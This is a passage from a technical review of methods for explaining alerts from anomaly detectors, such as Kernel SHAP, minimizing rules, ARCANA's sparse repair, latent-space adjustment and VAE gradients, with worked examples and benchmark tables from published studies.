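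In the car manufacturer study, Antwarg and colleagues ran the autoencoder on 15,000 claims and flagged those whose error exceeded the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. They flagged 114 claims, less than 1% of the total. Experts at the company received the list with the coloured tables and had to decide which claims deserved further inspection.

The researchers interviewed four of the experts afterwards. They said the tables clearly indicated how to examine a claim, and that they started with the darkest contributing features. They found the tables more useful for complicated claims than for common, easy ones. They needed a day to get used to the display.

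Antwarg and colleagues also report that the top one to three features in the explanation were enough to account for the anomaly in more than 85 percent of the claims. They do not say who judged this or by what standard. An explanation that sounds right to an expert may still be wrong, and there was no independent record of what had gone wrong in each claim to check the explanations against.

The study also had no comparison group of experts who worked through the same claims with only the raw-error ranking or with no explanation. The interviews therefore support the claim that experts liked the tables and could use them, but not that the tables made decisions faster or more accurate. The paper's first version calls this part a user study, while the journal version, *Explaining anomalies detected by autoencoders using Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021), calls it an expert evaluation.

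### Faulty circuits as a benchmark

Three of the four researchers later helped to build a test in which the exact explanation for every anomaly is known. In *Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth*, Antwarg Friedman, Galed and colleagues (2024) used four standard digital circuits with 5 to 14 inputs. They made four faulty versions of each circuit, each time reversing the logic of one gate, for example by turning an AND into a NAND. They listed the outputs for every possible combination of inputs. A combination is anomalous if at least one output differs from the intact circuit's.

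The right answer is the set of inputs that influence the wrong output. An algorithm finds it by working backwards from that output. At each gate, it finds the smallest group of incoming signals that would change the gate's result if flipped, and it follows those signals back to the circuit's inputs. In one example from the smallest circuit, a NAND gate combines two inner signals, 0 and 1, to give an output of 1. Only flipping the 0 would change that output, so the algorithm follows that signal back through an AND gate to a single input, the fifth.

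Antwarg Friedman and colleagues object to tests that alter one feature and treat it as the correct answer, as Takeishi and Kawahara did, because such tests ignore the relations between features. Their own circuits respect those relations but test something different, because the fault is in a gate and none of the inputs is wrong. A high score means that a method found the inputs on which the wrong output depends, which is a form of faithfulness, but not that it located the fault.

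The detector is also simpler than a real one. It uses a direct mapping between the tables of the intact and faulty circuits instead of a trained neural network, so the wrong outputs are known exactly and no error spreads to the inputs. This isolates the part of the method that uses SHAP, since the raw errors show which output is wrong but not which inputs are responsible.

The table shows the share of correct inputs among the top k ranked inputs, where k is the number of correct inputs. Sampling SHAP is related to Kernel SHAP but estimates Shapley values by random sampling, without fitting a linear model.

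| Circuit | Inputs | Kernel SHAP | Sampling SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C17 | 5 | 0.803 | 0.787 | 0.506 |
| 74182 | 9 | 0.646 | 0.692 | 0.450 |
| 74283 | 9 | 0.680 | 0.653 | 0.504 |
| 74181 | 14 | 0.634 | 0.687 | 0.117 |

Kernel SHAP usually ranked a correct input at or near the top. Its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1/rank for the first correct input) was between 0.86 and 0.92, where 1 would mean that a correct input always came first. But on the three larger circuits, about a third of the inputs a reviewer would take from the top of the list were wrong, even though the detector made no errors.

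These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Antwarg Friedman and colleagues chose the best background set size for each circuit by comparing the results with the correct answers, which an engineer with a real alert doesn't have. They tried sizes up to 80 percent of the data.

They also added two, four or six meaningless inputs to three of the circuits. On a measure of lost accuracy where lower is better, both SHAP methods scored between 0.23 and 0.54 and LIME between 0.96 and 2.21. The measure divides the remaining error by the accuracy without noise, so part of LIME's poor result comes from its lower accuracy without noise. LIME also draws its altered values from a normal distribution, which may disadvantage it on inputs that can only be 0 or 1.

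SHAP does not always outperform LIME. When Tritscher and colleagues applied both methods to the total anomaly score of an autoencoder for accounting fraud, LIME scored 75.7 out of 100 for agreement with auditors' labels and SHAP scored 74.4. SHAP's results varied far more across the 86 fraud cases, with a standard deviation of 17.1 compared with 3.9 for LIME.

### The background set

Kernel SHAP is still used to explain autoencoders. Oswal, Shinde and Murli (2025), in *Unveiling anomalies in industrial control systems*, applied it to a water treatment plant's detector, which reads 51 channels over 12 time steps. Every application requires choosing a background set. Antwarg and colleagues used 200 records without a selection rule and left finding a better choice to further research.

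The choice of reference values can reverse the labels in a reviewer's table. Suppose two thermometers read 5 and 1, and PCA rebuilds the first reading as 3, which is too low. With reference values of 0, the second reading raises the rebuilt value by 0.5 and so offsets the error, but with reference values of 5, it lowers the rebuilt value by 2 and so contributes to the error.

Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025), in *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, found a similar effect in models that forecast the electricity use of buildings. They adopted the division into contributing and offsetting inputs, comparing the forecast with the actual consumption. In one alert for a home, a model predicted 1.60 when the true value was 4.75. For that same model and alert, date and time features such as the month ranked highest when the background set was chosen at random,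 but past consumption and weather features ranked highest when it consisted of the 100 training records most similar to the flagged one.

Noorchenarboo and Grolinger recommend background records that resemble the flagged one because these made the attributions less variable. Across data from a home, a factory, a clinic, a shop and an office building, the spread of Kernel SHAP values fell by between 32 and 70 percent, although the reduction for the shop was not statistically significant. However, they measured this spread across different anomalies, not across repeated explanations of the same one. Some reduction is also to be expected, because the attributions add up to the difference between the model's forecast and its average forecast for the background set. That difference is likely to be smaller when the background records resemble the flagged one, which would shrink the attributions.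 The researchers had no record of what caused each anomaly, so they could not test whether similar records identified the right features more often than random ones.

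## Correlated sensors: choosing values for the features left out

Shapley values depend on what replaces the features left out. If sensors are closely correlated, that choice can determine which sensor the method identifies. Researchers have tried fixed values, averages that depend on the features still present, and values that make the anomaly score as small as possible. Others skip Shapley values and search for a small change to the data that would end the alert.

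### Fixed values, conditional averages and minima

The simplest choice is a fixed reference value, such as a feature's average in normal data. Because this value does not depend on the other features, it can produce combinations that never occur in normal operation. Deleting parts of the input, which is possible with text, causes similar problems. *X-WAD* (Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin, 2026) describes them for a detector of malicious web requests, where pieces of a request are removed one at a time. The shortened request may be malformed, which can raise the score by itself. And if an attack consists of several related pieces, the score stays high when only one is removed, so each piece looks less important than it is. Shapley values reduce this second problem because calculating them also involves removing pieces in groups.

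Takeishi instead averaged the PCA error over the values absent features could take given the present ones. This accounts for correlations, but few detectors besides probabilistic PCA have an exact formula for the average. Researchers usually approximate it with similar training records.

Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores*, the current version of their paper, propose a rule designed for anomaly scores. It gives the absent features whatever nearby values make the score smallest:

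v(S; x) = min e(y), over all y in Mₓ with y_S = x_S.

Here x is the flagged point, S is the set of present features, e is the anomaly score and Mₓ is a neighbourhood of x. The result is the part of the score that the present features cause even when the other features are set to make the score as low as possible. The rule needs no background set and works for any detector whose score has gradients.

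The rule extends Alcala and Qin's reconstruction-based contribution, which is the drop in a PCA anomaly score when one feature, i, is set to the value that minimizes the score. Without the neighbourhood limit, that drop is v(N) − v(N without i), one of the terms that the Shapley formula averages.

Limiting the search to a neighbourhood matters because autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct some points that are far from all normal data. An unlimited search could end at one of these points and make a faulty reading look harmless.

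For normally distributed data, the conditional mean is also the most probable value. In a PCA model with little noise, conditional averages and the minimizing rule therefore fill in nearly the same numbers. They also share the weakness of fitting the absent features to a faulty one. For example, if a small car's weight is wrongly set to the maximum, both methods give the car a large engine.

### Why two features are not enough

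The earlier example, in which normal data satisfy x₁ = 2·x₂, shows how much the choice matters. The point (2, 0) has an anomaly score of 0.8. This score could arise because feature 1 rose from 0 to 2, or because feature 2 fell from 1 to 0.

With reference values of 0, the score is 0.8 when only feature 1 is present and 0 when only feature 2 is present, so feature 1 receives the whole score. With the minimizing rule and no limit on distance, when only one feature is present, the other can be given a value that puts the point on the line. The score therefore stays at 0 until both are present, and each feature receives half of it.

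| Values for absent features | Shapley value, feature 1 | Shapley value, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at (0, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Fixed at (1, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fixed at (2, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Minimizing rule | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All three fixed references are normal points. For a reference of (2t, t), the Shapley values are 0.8(1 − t) and 0.8t, so an engineer can get any split of the 0.8 total by choosing t between 0 and 1. Using (0, 0) as the reference means assuming that the features were at 0 before the fault.

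Looking for the smallest repair doesn't settle the matter either, because the size of a repair depends on the units. Raising feature 2 by 1 or lowering feature 1 by 2 restores normality, so the smallest single-feature repair changes feature 2. But if feature 1 were measured in units twice as large, the point would be (1, 0) and both repairs would have size 1.

No method can tell from these two readings whether feature 1 rose or feature 2 fell, because both changes produce the same pair. A third correlated feature can distinguish them. Suppose feature 3 normally equals feature 2, so normal points have the form (2t, t, t). The readings are then (2, 0, 0) if feature 1 rose and (2, 0, 1) if feature 2 fell. The table compares the squared errors of one-component PCA with the Shapley values under the minimizing rule, listing the features in order.

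| Readings | Change | Squared errors | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | Feature 1 rose from 0 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.44 | 0.71, 0.31, 0.31 |
| (2, 0, 1) | Feature 2 fell from 1 | 0.11, 0.69, 0.03 | 0.24, 0.49, 0.09 |

At (2, 0, 0), features 2 and 3 agree with each other and disagree with feature 1. Changing feature 1 alone brings the score to 0, while changing only one of the others leaves it at 0.8. The Shapley values rank feature 1 first, even though the squared errors are equal. The two normal features together still receive almost half of the score.

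This works like a majority vote and depends on faults being rare. If features 2 and 3 had both fallen from 1 to 0, for instance because they share a power supply, the readings would also be (2, 0, 0).

### Two shortcuts

An engineer can rarely say how large the neighbourhood Mₓ should be for each point. Takeishi and Kawahara therefore replace it with a penalty on distance. For each set S, they keep the present features fixed and look for a local minimum of

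e(y) + (γ / |Sᶜ|) · Σ dist(yᵢ, xᵢ),

where Sᶜ is the set of absent features, the sum runs over those features, dist is a measure of distance and γ sets the strength of the penalty. They then record the score e at the minimum without the penalty. The choice of γ made little difference. As they raised it from 0.001 to 10 for one type of detector, the quality of the rankings varied by at most 0.04 on five of six datasets and by 0.06 on the sixth, on a scale from 0 to 1.

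That still requires a separate search for every subset, or 1,024 searches for ten features. Their second shortcut needs only eleven:

1. Run the search once with all features free to move.
2. Run it once for each feature, with only that feature fixed.
3. For any larger set S, fill in the absent features with the average of the results for the members of S and the result with everything free.
4. Estimate the Shapley values with the same weighted regression as Kernel SHAP, using 2,048 sampled subsets plus two for each feature.

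On breast cancer records with nine features, this cut the time to explain one alert of a variational autoencoder from 398 seconds to 15, while the quality of the ranking fell from 0.81 to 0.77. On thyroid records with six features, the time fell from 24 seconds to 6 and the quality stayed at 0.75. Takeishi and Kawahara found the full search infeasible for larger datasets.

The averaging can break a tie between two features just because of their units. At (2, 0), with squared distances and a very weak penalty, it changes the Shapley values from 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.34 and 0.46, which ranks feature 2 first. Scaling the features to equal variance, as Takeishi and Kawahara did for their numeric data, restores the tie here.

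### Results by detector and dataset

Takeishi and Kawahara tested the fast version on six public datasets and four detectors. The first detector, a Gaussian mixture model, describes normal data as a blend of several normal distributions and scores a point by the negative logarithm of its probability density. Two more use a variational autoencoder, one scoring points by reconstruction error and the other by a bound on the negative log-probability of the data. The fourth, DAGMM, fits a Gaussian mixture to an autoencoder's compressed form of the data and its reconstruction errors.

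They took normal test points and shifted one randomly chosen feature by between one and two standard deviations. In the lymphography data, which has only yes-or-no features, they flipped one value instead. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the altered feature under the minimizing rule, next to the expected score for a random order.

| Dataset (number of features) | Random order | Gaussian mixture | Autoencoder error | Autoencoder bound | DAGMM |
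|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid (6) | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Breast cancer (9) | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Network attacks (10) | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Lymphography (59) | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Musk molecules (166) | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Heart arrhythmia (274) | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.17 |

Other methods also did poorly on many of the DAGMM scores. Takeishi and Kawahara suspect that features interact too strongly in that score for it to be divided cleanly among them.

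For the variational autoencoder's reconstruction error, they compared the rule with several alternatives. Kernel SHAP's background set was either eight cluster centres of the training data or the eight training records closest to the flagged point. The "free repair" column ranks features by how far each moves when the search may change all of them.

| Dataset | Raw error | Integrated gradients | Kernel SHAP, cluster centres | Kernel SHAP, neighbours | Free repair | Minimizing rule |
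|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Breast cancer | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Network attacks | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Lymphography | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| Musk molecules | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Heart arrhythmia | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.71 |

The minimizing rule hardly improves on the raw-error ranking here. It does better on two datasets, worse on two and equally well on two. A reviewer who checks the top three features would find the altered one in 78 to 99 percent of cases with the minimizing rule and in 75 to 98 percent with raw errors, which require no extra computation.

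The minimizing rule's advantage is much larger for the Gaussian mixture than for the autoencoder. The mixture's counterpart of the raw-error ranking orders features by how improbable each reading is by itself. It scored 0.08 on the musk data, against 0.97 for the minimizing rule, and 0.22 on the arrhythmia data, against 0.49. A shift of one or two standard deviations is not unusual for a single reading, but it may be inconsistent with many correlated ones. The autoencoder rebuilds each feature from all of them, so its reconstruction errors already reflect such inconsistencies. This probably explains why the rule improves so little on the raw-error ranking.

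The results also bear on whether background records similar to the flagged one help to find the right feature, which Noorchenarboo and Grolinger could not determine. Choosing neighbours instead of cluster centres improved Kernel SHAP on five of the six datasets, and on the network data it raised the score from 0.36 to 0.91. On the lymphography data, neither version did better than a random order. Across all 24 combinations of dataset and detector, the median score was 0.36 with cluster centres, 0.72 with neighbours, 0.69 for integrated gradients and 0.76 for the minimizing rule. When two or three features were altered at once, the minimizing rule lost its lead over integrated gradients. Both had a median area under the ROC curve of 0.89 for two features and 0.86 for three.

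For real anomalies, no one had recorded which features were at fault, so Takeishi and Kawahara trained a classifier on labelled normal and anomalous points and explained its output with Kernel SHAP. They treated the top feature as correct if its attribution was at least twice the next largest. Only three datasets had enough such cases. With the autoencoder's reconstruction error, the minimizing rule scored 0.87 on the thyroid data, 0.66 on the network data and 0.10 on the musk data, compared with 0.87, 0.64 and 0.06 for raw errors. Free repair scored 0.63 on the musk data, and Takeishi and Kawahara could not explain why it did so much better there. Because the reference answers come from another attribution method, the scores measure agreement between explanations more than localization.

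Takeishi and Kawahara conclude that no method always wins and advise using several together.

### How a normal sensor gets a high Shapley value

A ranking of sensors can be right even when the attribution values behind it are misleading. Misleading values matter if an engineer sends a technician to every sensor whose value exceeds a threshold. Blum and colleagues studied such thresholds for an anomaly score that is a negative log density, not an autoencoder's reconstruction error. For a subset of sensors, they use the density of those sensors' readings alone, so they don't need to fill in values for the others.

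The theorem that Shapley values have no benefit for independent sensors follows from the rules of logarithms. The joint density of independent readings is the product of their separate densities, so a group's score, the negative logarithm of its joint density, is the sum of its members' scores. Sensor i adds −ln fᵢ(xᵢ) to the total regardless of which sensors are already present, where fᵢ is the density of that sensor's normal readings. Its Shapley value, which averages this contribution over all orders of adding the sensors, is therefore the score of its reading alone.

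Correlation changes this. Take two sensors with means of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of ρ = 0.9. The normal sensor reads 0 and the faulty one reads 5. Leaving out constants, the score is 0²/2 = 0 for the normal sensor alone and 5²/2 = 12.5 for the faulty sensor alone. For both together it is

(x₁² + x₂² − 2ρx₁x₂) / (2(1 − ρ²)) = 25 / 0.38 ≈ 65.8.

The normal sensor adds nothing if it comes first. If it comes second, it adds 65.8 − 12.5 = 53.3, because a reading of 0 is very unlikely when the other sensor reads 5. Its Shapley value is the average, about 27. The faulty sensor adds 12.5 if it comes first and 65.8 if it comes second, an average of about 39. The constants add another 0.5 to each.

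In normal data, these Shapley values average about 1. The faulty sensor ranks first, but a threshold of 10, say, would flag both sensors. More generally, if the faulty sensor reads a and the normal one is at its mean, the normal sensor's value is

a²ρ² / (4(1 − ρ²)),

apart from the constant. It grows with the square of the fault, so a large enough fault pushes the normal sensor over any fixed threshold. Blum and colleagues observed this in simulations with a correlation of 0.8 and shifts of 1 to 20 in the other sensor's readings.

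The ranking does not reliably identify the faulty sensor. The two Shapley values differ by (x₂² − x₁²)/2, so the sensor further from its mean always ranks first. If the reading of 5 were correct and the other sensor were stuck at 0, the healthy sensor would rank first.

Minimizing over absent sensors doesn't solve the problem. Without a penalty on distance, Takeishi and Kawahara's rule also gives 26.6 and 39.1 for this score. Their experiments tested only how well methods rank the features, so the rule's good results don't show that a fixed threshold on its values would work.

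In this example, the two sensors are easier to tell apart by how far correcting each one lowers the score. Moving the faulty sensor from 5 to 0 lowers the score from 65.8 to 0. The best correction of the normal sensor moves it to 4.5 and still leaves a score of 12.5.

### Searching for a small repair

Repair methods search for a change that would make the flagged data normal and report which features it affects. The search has to favour changes to few features. In a PCA detector, the normal point closest to a flagged point is its reconstruction, so without this preference, ranking features by the size of their corrections gives the same order as ranking them by raw error. Free repair, which had no such preference, scored only 0.03 to 0.20 on the autoencoder errors of the three largest datasets.

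ARCANA, short for anomaly root cause analysis, adds such a preference. Roelofs, Lutz and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoder-based anomaly root cause analysis for wind turbines*, assume that a failure usually affects only a few sensors directly. For a flagged point x, the method finds a corrected point x′ that minimizes

(1 − α) · ½ ‖x′ − g(f(x′))‖² + α · Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|,

where f is the encoder and g is the decoder. The squared term is small when the autoencoder can rebuild the corrected point. The sum of absolute changes encourages the search to leave most features exactly as they are. Standard gradient methods carry out the search without retraining the autoencoder, starting from the reconstruction errors. The absolute corrections, averaged over the period of the alert and scaled to sum to 1, are the importances that a reviewer sees.

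At the point (2, 0), with PCA as the detector and α = 0.1, the search raises feature 2 from 0 to 0.86 and leaves feature 1 unchanged. This answer is clear, but it depends on the preference for small changes and would be wrong if feature 1 had jumped. With α = 0.8, the value Roelofs and colleagues used, the search would change nothing at this point. For readings of the form (x₁, 0), it would start correcting feature 2 only if x₁ exceeded 10.

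Roelofs and colleagues tested ARCANA on public data from a wind farm, with 55 measurements per turbine averaged over ten minutes. They trained an autoencoder on a year of one turbine's data, then added a steadily growing error to that turbine's wind speed readings in a week without recorded failures. ARCANA gave wind speed more than 80 percent of the importance and every other feature less than 10 percent. Ranking the features by raw error, scaled by each feature's variability, also put wind speed first, but only just ahead of a generator bearing temperature.

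Two cases came from an offshore wind farm in the German North Sea with about 250 measurements per turbine. In February 2020, a wind speed sensor broke, and both ARCANA and the scaled raw errors ranked its measurement first. ARCANA gave it 45 percent and put the relative wind direction second with 15 percent. The scaled raw errors were also high for unrelated measurements, such as one from the voltage converter, because some sensors had stayed almost constant during the alert and dividing by their small variability inflated their errors.

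In May 2020, refitting a converter part changed the conductivity of the converter's water, and an alert followed. The raw errors pointed to the voltage of a power pack. ARCANA correctly ranked water conductivity first, but gave it only about 12 percent of the importance. Roelofs and colleagues could not explain why a temperature ranked second. They picked both cases from alerts that turned out to be technically relevant, so the cases do not show how often the method is right.

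*ARCANA*, the guide to the Energy Fault Detector software package, which includes the method, treats a large correction as a sign that the feature contributed strongly to the anomaly. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* uses the same package and reports the three features with the largest average corrections as candidate causes. When sensors are correlated, several sets of corrections may work about equally well. Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, most failures have more than one possible explanation, and they suggest extending ARCANA to return several.

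### Ignoring the readings that do not fit

Ikeda, Tajiri and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation of Dimensions Contributing to Detected Anomalies with Variational Autoencoders*, adjust the compressed form instead of the input. A faulty reading distorts the compressed form and so causes smearing. They therefore look for a compressed form that explains most of the readings well and ignore the few that fit worst. With N features, of which K are ignored, they maximize

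N/(N − K) · E_q[ Σ log p(xᵢ | z) ] − KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ).

Here z is the compressed form, q(z) is the distribution they adjust, and p(xᵢ | z) is the probability density the decoder gives to reading xᵢ. The sum leaves out the K ignored features, and the factor in front makes up for their absence. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z) is from p(z), the distribution the model assumes for z, and so discourages implausible compressed forms.

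The search proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the compressed form that the encoder produces. Set K to the number of features whose expected probability falls below a limit taken from normal data.
2. Adjust q(z) to increase the objective, updating which K features fit worst along the way.
3. If the result is still worse than the average for normal data, raise K by 10 percent of the number of features and start again from the encoder's output.
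4. Name every feature whose expected probability under the final q(z) is below the limit.

The number of features named can differ from K, because a feature temporarily left out of the search is not named if it still fits the final compressed form.

Ikeda and colleagues compared this with the variational autoencoder's raw errors and with their own earlier method, which searches for a sparse correction to the input of a plain autoencoder. Roelofs and colleagues describe that earlier method as similar to ARCANA, so the comparison gives some idea of how sparse repair performs over many trials. In each trial, Ikeda and colleagues replaced a share of a normal point's features with values three to five standard deviations from the mean, which is zero after scaling. The table shows the results over 20 trials with 10 percent of the features replaced. The F1 score combines false alarms and misses,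 and a perfect score is 1. The numbers in brackets are the average numbers of normal features named and altered features missed.

| Dataset (number of features) | Sparse repair | Raw error | Adjusted compressed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart arrhythmia (274) | 0.90 (6.35, 0.05) | 0.92 (1.3, 2.7) | 0.96 (1.15, 0.85) |
| Handwritten digits (100) | 0.76 (5.45, 0.85) | 0.83 (0.45, 2.55) | 0.87 (0.4, 1.9) |
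| Musk molecules (166) | 0.82 (8.4, 0) | 0.96 (0.55, 0.65) | 0.97 (0.4, 0.5) |
| Network attacks (118) | 0.69 (12.75, 0.1) | 0.58 (4.3, 4.65) | 0.79 (1.45, 2.25) |

Sparse repair missed almost no altered features but flagged many normal ones. On the network data, a technician following its list would have checked about 13 normal features per alert. Adjusting the compressed form had the best F1 score on every dataset. Its lead over raw errors was only 0.01 on the musk data and was clearest on the network data, where raw errors produced many false alarms and misses. The comparison with sparse repair is less direct because sparse repair was used to explain a different autoencoder.

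As the share of altered features rose to 60 percent, the F1 score for adjusting the compressed form stayed between 0.78 and 0.99. Sparse repair often improved as more features were altered, even though it assumes that few are. Ikeda and colleagues attribute this to there being fewer normal features left to misidentify as altered.

They also tried judging each feature only by its deviation from its own normal distribution, which is close to what Van den Kerkhof and colleagues had recommended for sensors in process monitoring. The F1 scores were around 0.6. They do not say whether false alarms or misses lowered the scores, but the shifts were large enough that misses seem unlikely to be the only cause.

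Finally, Ikeda and colleagues applied the method to real heart recordings. They trained the autoencoder on normal recordings only and compared the features the method selected with descriptions of each condition on a medical website. For old anterior infarctions, damage from an earlier heart attack, the method selected changes in the Q waves at two electrodes where doctors look for them. For left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, the selected features included a longer main heartbeat signal, one of the standard signs. For coronary artery disease, the selected features varied with no clear pattern. Ikeda and colleagues point out that the disease's symptoms also differ greatly from person to person, but the method may simply have failed to find the relevant features.

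## Network traffic: gradients of a variational autoencoder

Shapley values and repair searches run the detector many times for every alert, whereas a gradient takes one backward pass through the network, which suits large volumes of data. *GEE* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to explain alerts in an internet provider's traffic, where two days of records gave six million data points. The detector is a variational autoencoder, and the gradients are those of its training objective, the variational lower bound.

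Storing every packet that crosses a large network is impractical, so routers export NetFlow records, each of which summarizes packets with the same source, destination, ports and protocol. Nguyen and colleagues grouped these records by source address in sliding three-minute windows and computed 53 features for each address and window. The features include the mean and standard deviation of packet and byte counts, the share of traffic on ports used by common applications such as web browsing, and the entropy of destination addresses, which is high when traffic spreads evenly over many of them. An alert therefore identifies an address and a time, and the explanation has to add what was odd about the traffic.

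### The lower bound, term by term

The encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the compressed form z. These define a normal distribution, q(z | x). The model draws z = μ + σε from it, where ε is standard normal noise. The decoder g then rebuilds the features from z. *Novel Applications for VAE-based Anomaly Detection Systems* (2022) notes that writing the draw this way makes it possible to compute gradients through the random step.

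Ideally, training would maximize log p(x), the log-probability density the model assigns to the data. That requires an average over every possible z, which is usually intractable, so training maximizes a lower bound:

L(x) = E_q[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ) ≤ log p(x).

The expectation measures how well the decoder predicts the data from compressed forms drawn from q. If the decoder models each feature as normally distributed around its reconstructed value with a fixed variance s², then log p(x | z) is −‖x − g(z)‖² / (2s²) plus a constant. Maximizing the expectation then means minimizing the average squared reconstruction error.

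The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p(z), which is usually a standard normal distribution. For each number in the compressed form, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1. The term limits how much information about the input the compressed form can carry. GEE depends on this limit because its compressed form has 100 numbers, more than the 53 features.

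*Semi-Supervised Learning of Bearing Anomaly Detection via Deep Variational Autoencoders* (2019) expresses the gap between log p(x) and the bound as a second divergence, between q(z | x) and the exact distribution of z given x. Training narrows this gap on the training data, but the gap may stay wide for an anomaly.

In the earlier example of two thermometers, let z be the room's deviation from its usual temperature, with variance 1, and let each reading be z plus noise of variance 1. The best encoder has mean (x₁ + x₂)/3 and variance 1/3. For readings of 5 and 1, the average rebuilt value of both is 2, which is lower than PCA's 3 because the KL term pulls z towards zero. The negative of the bound is 9.39, of which 5.59 comes from the first thermometer's reconstruction, 1.59 from the second's and 2.22 from the KL term.

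*Variational autoencoders for anomaly detection in choice modelling datasets* (2026) uses a sum of this kind as the anomaly score for data on people's choices, such as how they travel, and reports each variable's term. These terms are actual shares of the score, but as with raw reconstruction errors, an anomaly in one variable can raise the terms of others. The KL part of the score does not belong to any single variable.

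GEE scores a point by the mean squared difference between its features and their average reconstruction, without the KL term. *Iterative energy-based projection on a normal data manifold for anomaly localization* (2020) describes earlier work that also dropped this term because it seemed to harm detection. However, GEE's explanation is the gradient of the whole bound, including the KL term, so it explains a different number from the one used to raise the alert.

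### What the gradient measures

For a plain autoencoder that rebuilds x as h(x), the anomaly score is e(x) = Σ (xⱼ − hⱼ(x))². The chain rule gives

∂e/∂xᵢ = 2(xᵢ − hᵢ(x)) − 2 Σⱼ (xⱼ − hⱼ(x)) · ∂hⱼ(x)/∂xᵢ.

The term before the sum is twice the feature's signed error, or residual. The sum adds the feature's effect on every reconstructed value, including its own, with each effect weighted by that value's error. For PCA the sum is zero, so its gradient gives the same ranking as the raw errors.

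In a nonlinear model the sum can dominate. Suppose normal points satisfy x₂ = x₁², and an autoencoder keeps x₁ and rebuilds each point as (x₁, x₁²). It rebuilds the point (3, 1) as (3, 9), with residuals of 0 and −8 and a score of 64. The gradient is 96 for feature 1 and −16 for feature 2. Feature 1 ranks first despite its perfect reconstruction, because the rebuilt value of feature 2 depends strongly on feature 1. That ranking is correct if the anomaly arose because feature 1 rose from 1 to 3, but not if feature 2 fell from 9 to 1.

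Neither number is a share of the 64, and the rate of change at (3, 1) is accurate only near that point. Moving feature 1 back from 3 to 1 lowers the score by 64, but multiplying the gradient by the distance gives a predicted drop of 192. The gradient can even be zero for the faulty feature. If feature 1 falls from 3 to 0 while feature 2 stays at 9, the score is 81, but the gradient for feature 1 is 0 because x₁² is flat at 0.

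A ranking by gradient also depends on how the engineer scaled the data, because switching a feature from bytes to kilobytes multiplies its gradient by a thousand. Nguyen and colleagues scaled each feature either to the range from 0 to 1 or by its standard deviation. *SAGEGAN* (2026), which differentiates the anomaly score of a malware detector, describes the result as local sensitivity and warns against reading it as a causal explanation.

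The lower bound has a gradient with a simpler form in one important case. A feature affects the bound directly, through log p(x | z), and indirectly, through the encoder's μ and σ. If the encoder's output is the best possible for the point, small changes in μ and σ leave the bound unchanged to first order. Only the direct effect remains, and with the fixed variance assumed above,

∂L/∂xᵢ = −(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) / s²,

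where x̄ᵢ is the average rebuilt value. GEE squares this same residual to get its anomaly score. With an ideal encoder, then, ranking features by the size of the gradient would reproduce the raw-error ranking exactly. Real encoders are probably far from ideal on anomalies, so the rankings can differ, but there is no obvious reason why an encoder's mistakes should point to the faulty feature. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare the two rankings.

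It also matters which part of the bound one differentiates. *Unsupervised Anomaly Localization using Variational Auto-Encoders* (2019) defines separate scores for image pixels from the gradients of the whole bound, the reconstruction term and the KL term. For the thermometers at 5 and 1, the gradients are as follows:

| Function differentiated | First thermometer | Second thermometer |
|---|---|---|
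| GEE's kind of error, summed over features | 4.67 | −3.33 |
| KL term | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Lower bound | −3.00 | 1.00 |

The KL term depends on the readings only through the compressed form, which both thermometers shift equally, so its gradient is the same for both. *Unsupervised anomaly localization using VAE and beta-VAE* (Zhou, Deng and Wu, 2020) found that, on images, the reliability of this gradient depended entirely on the model's settings and the dataset. Differentiating the detector's own error, as *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* does for sound, at least explains the number that triggered the alert.

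The sign of a gradient depends on whether one differentiates the bound or its negative. The first thermometer's gradient of −3 means that a higher reading would lower the bound, so the reading is already too high. Nguyen and colleagues interpret a positive gradient as a value above normal, which is correct only if they differentiated the negative of the bound, the loss that training software minimizes.

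### Noise from random sampling

Software usually estimates the expectation in the bound from a few random draws of z, so the gradient of the same alert can vary from run to run. For the thermometers, a single draw gives gradients of −3 + 0.19ε and 1 + 0.19ε. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 0.19 to 0.02. The noise is too small to reverse the order here, but it could easily reorder features with similar gradients. Nguyen and colleagues do not state how many draws their explanations use. The KL term has an exact formula, so it adds no sampling noise.

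### Detecting attacks in UGR16

Nguyen and colleagues tested GEE on UGR16, a public dataset of real traffic from an internet provider with labelled attacks, some real and some generated for the dataset. They trained on two Saturdays in 2016 without using the labels or removing the attacks, and tested on three other days with 7.8 million data points. They counted a point as an attack if more than half of its flows were labelled as attacks.

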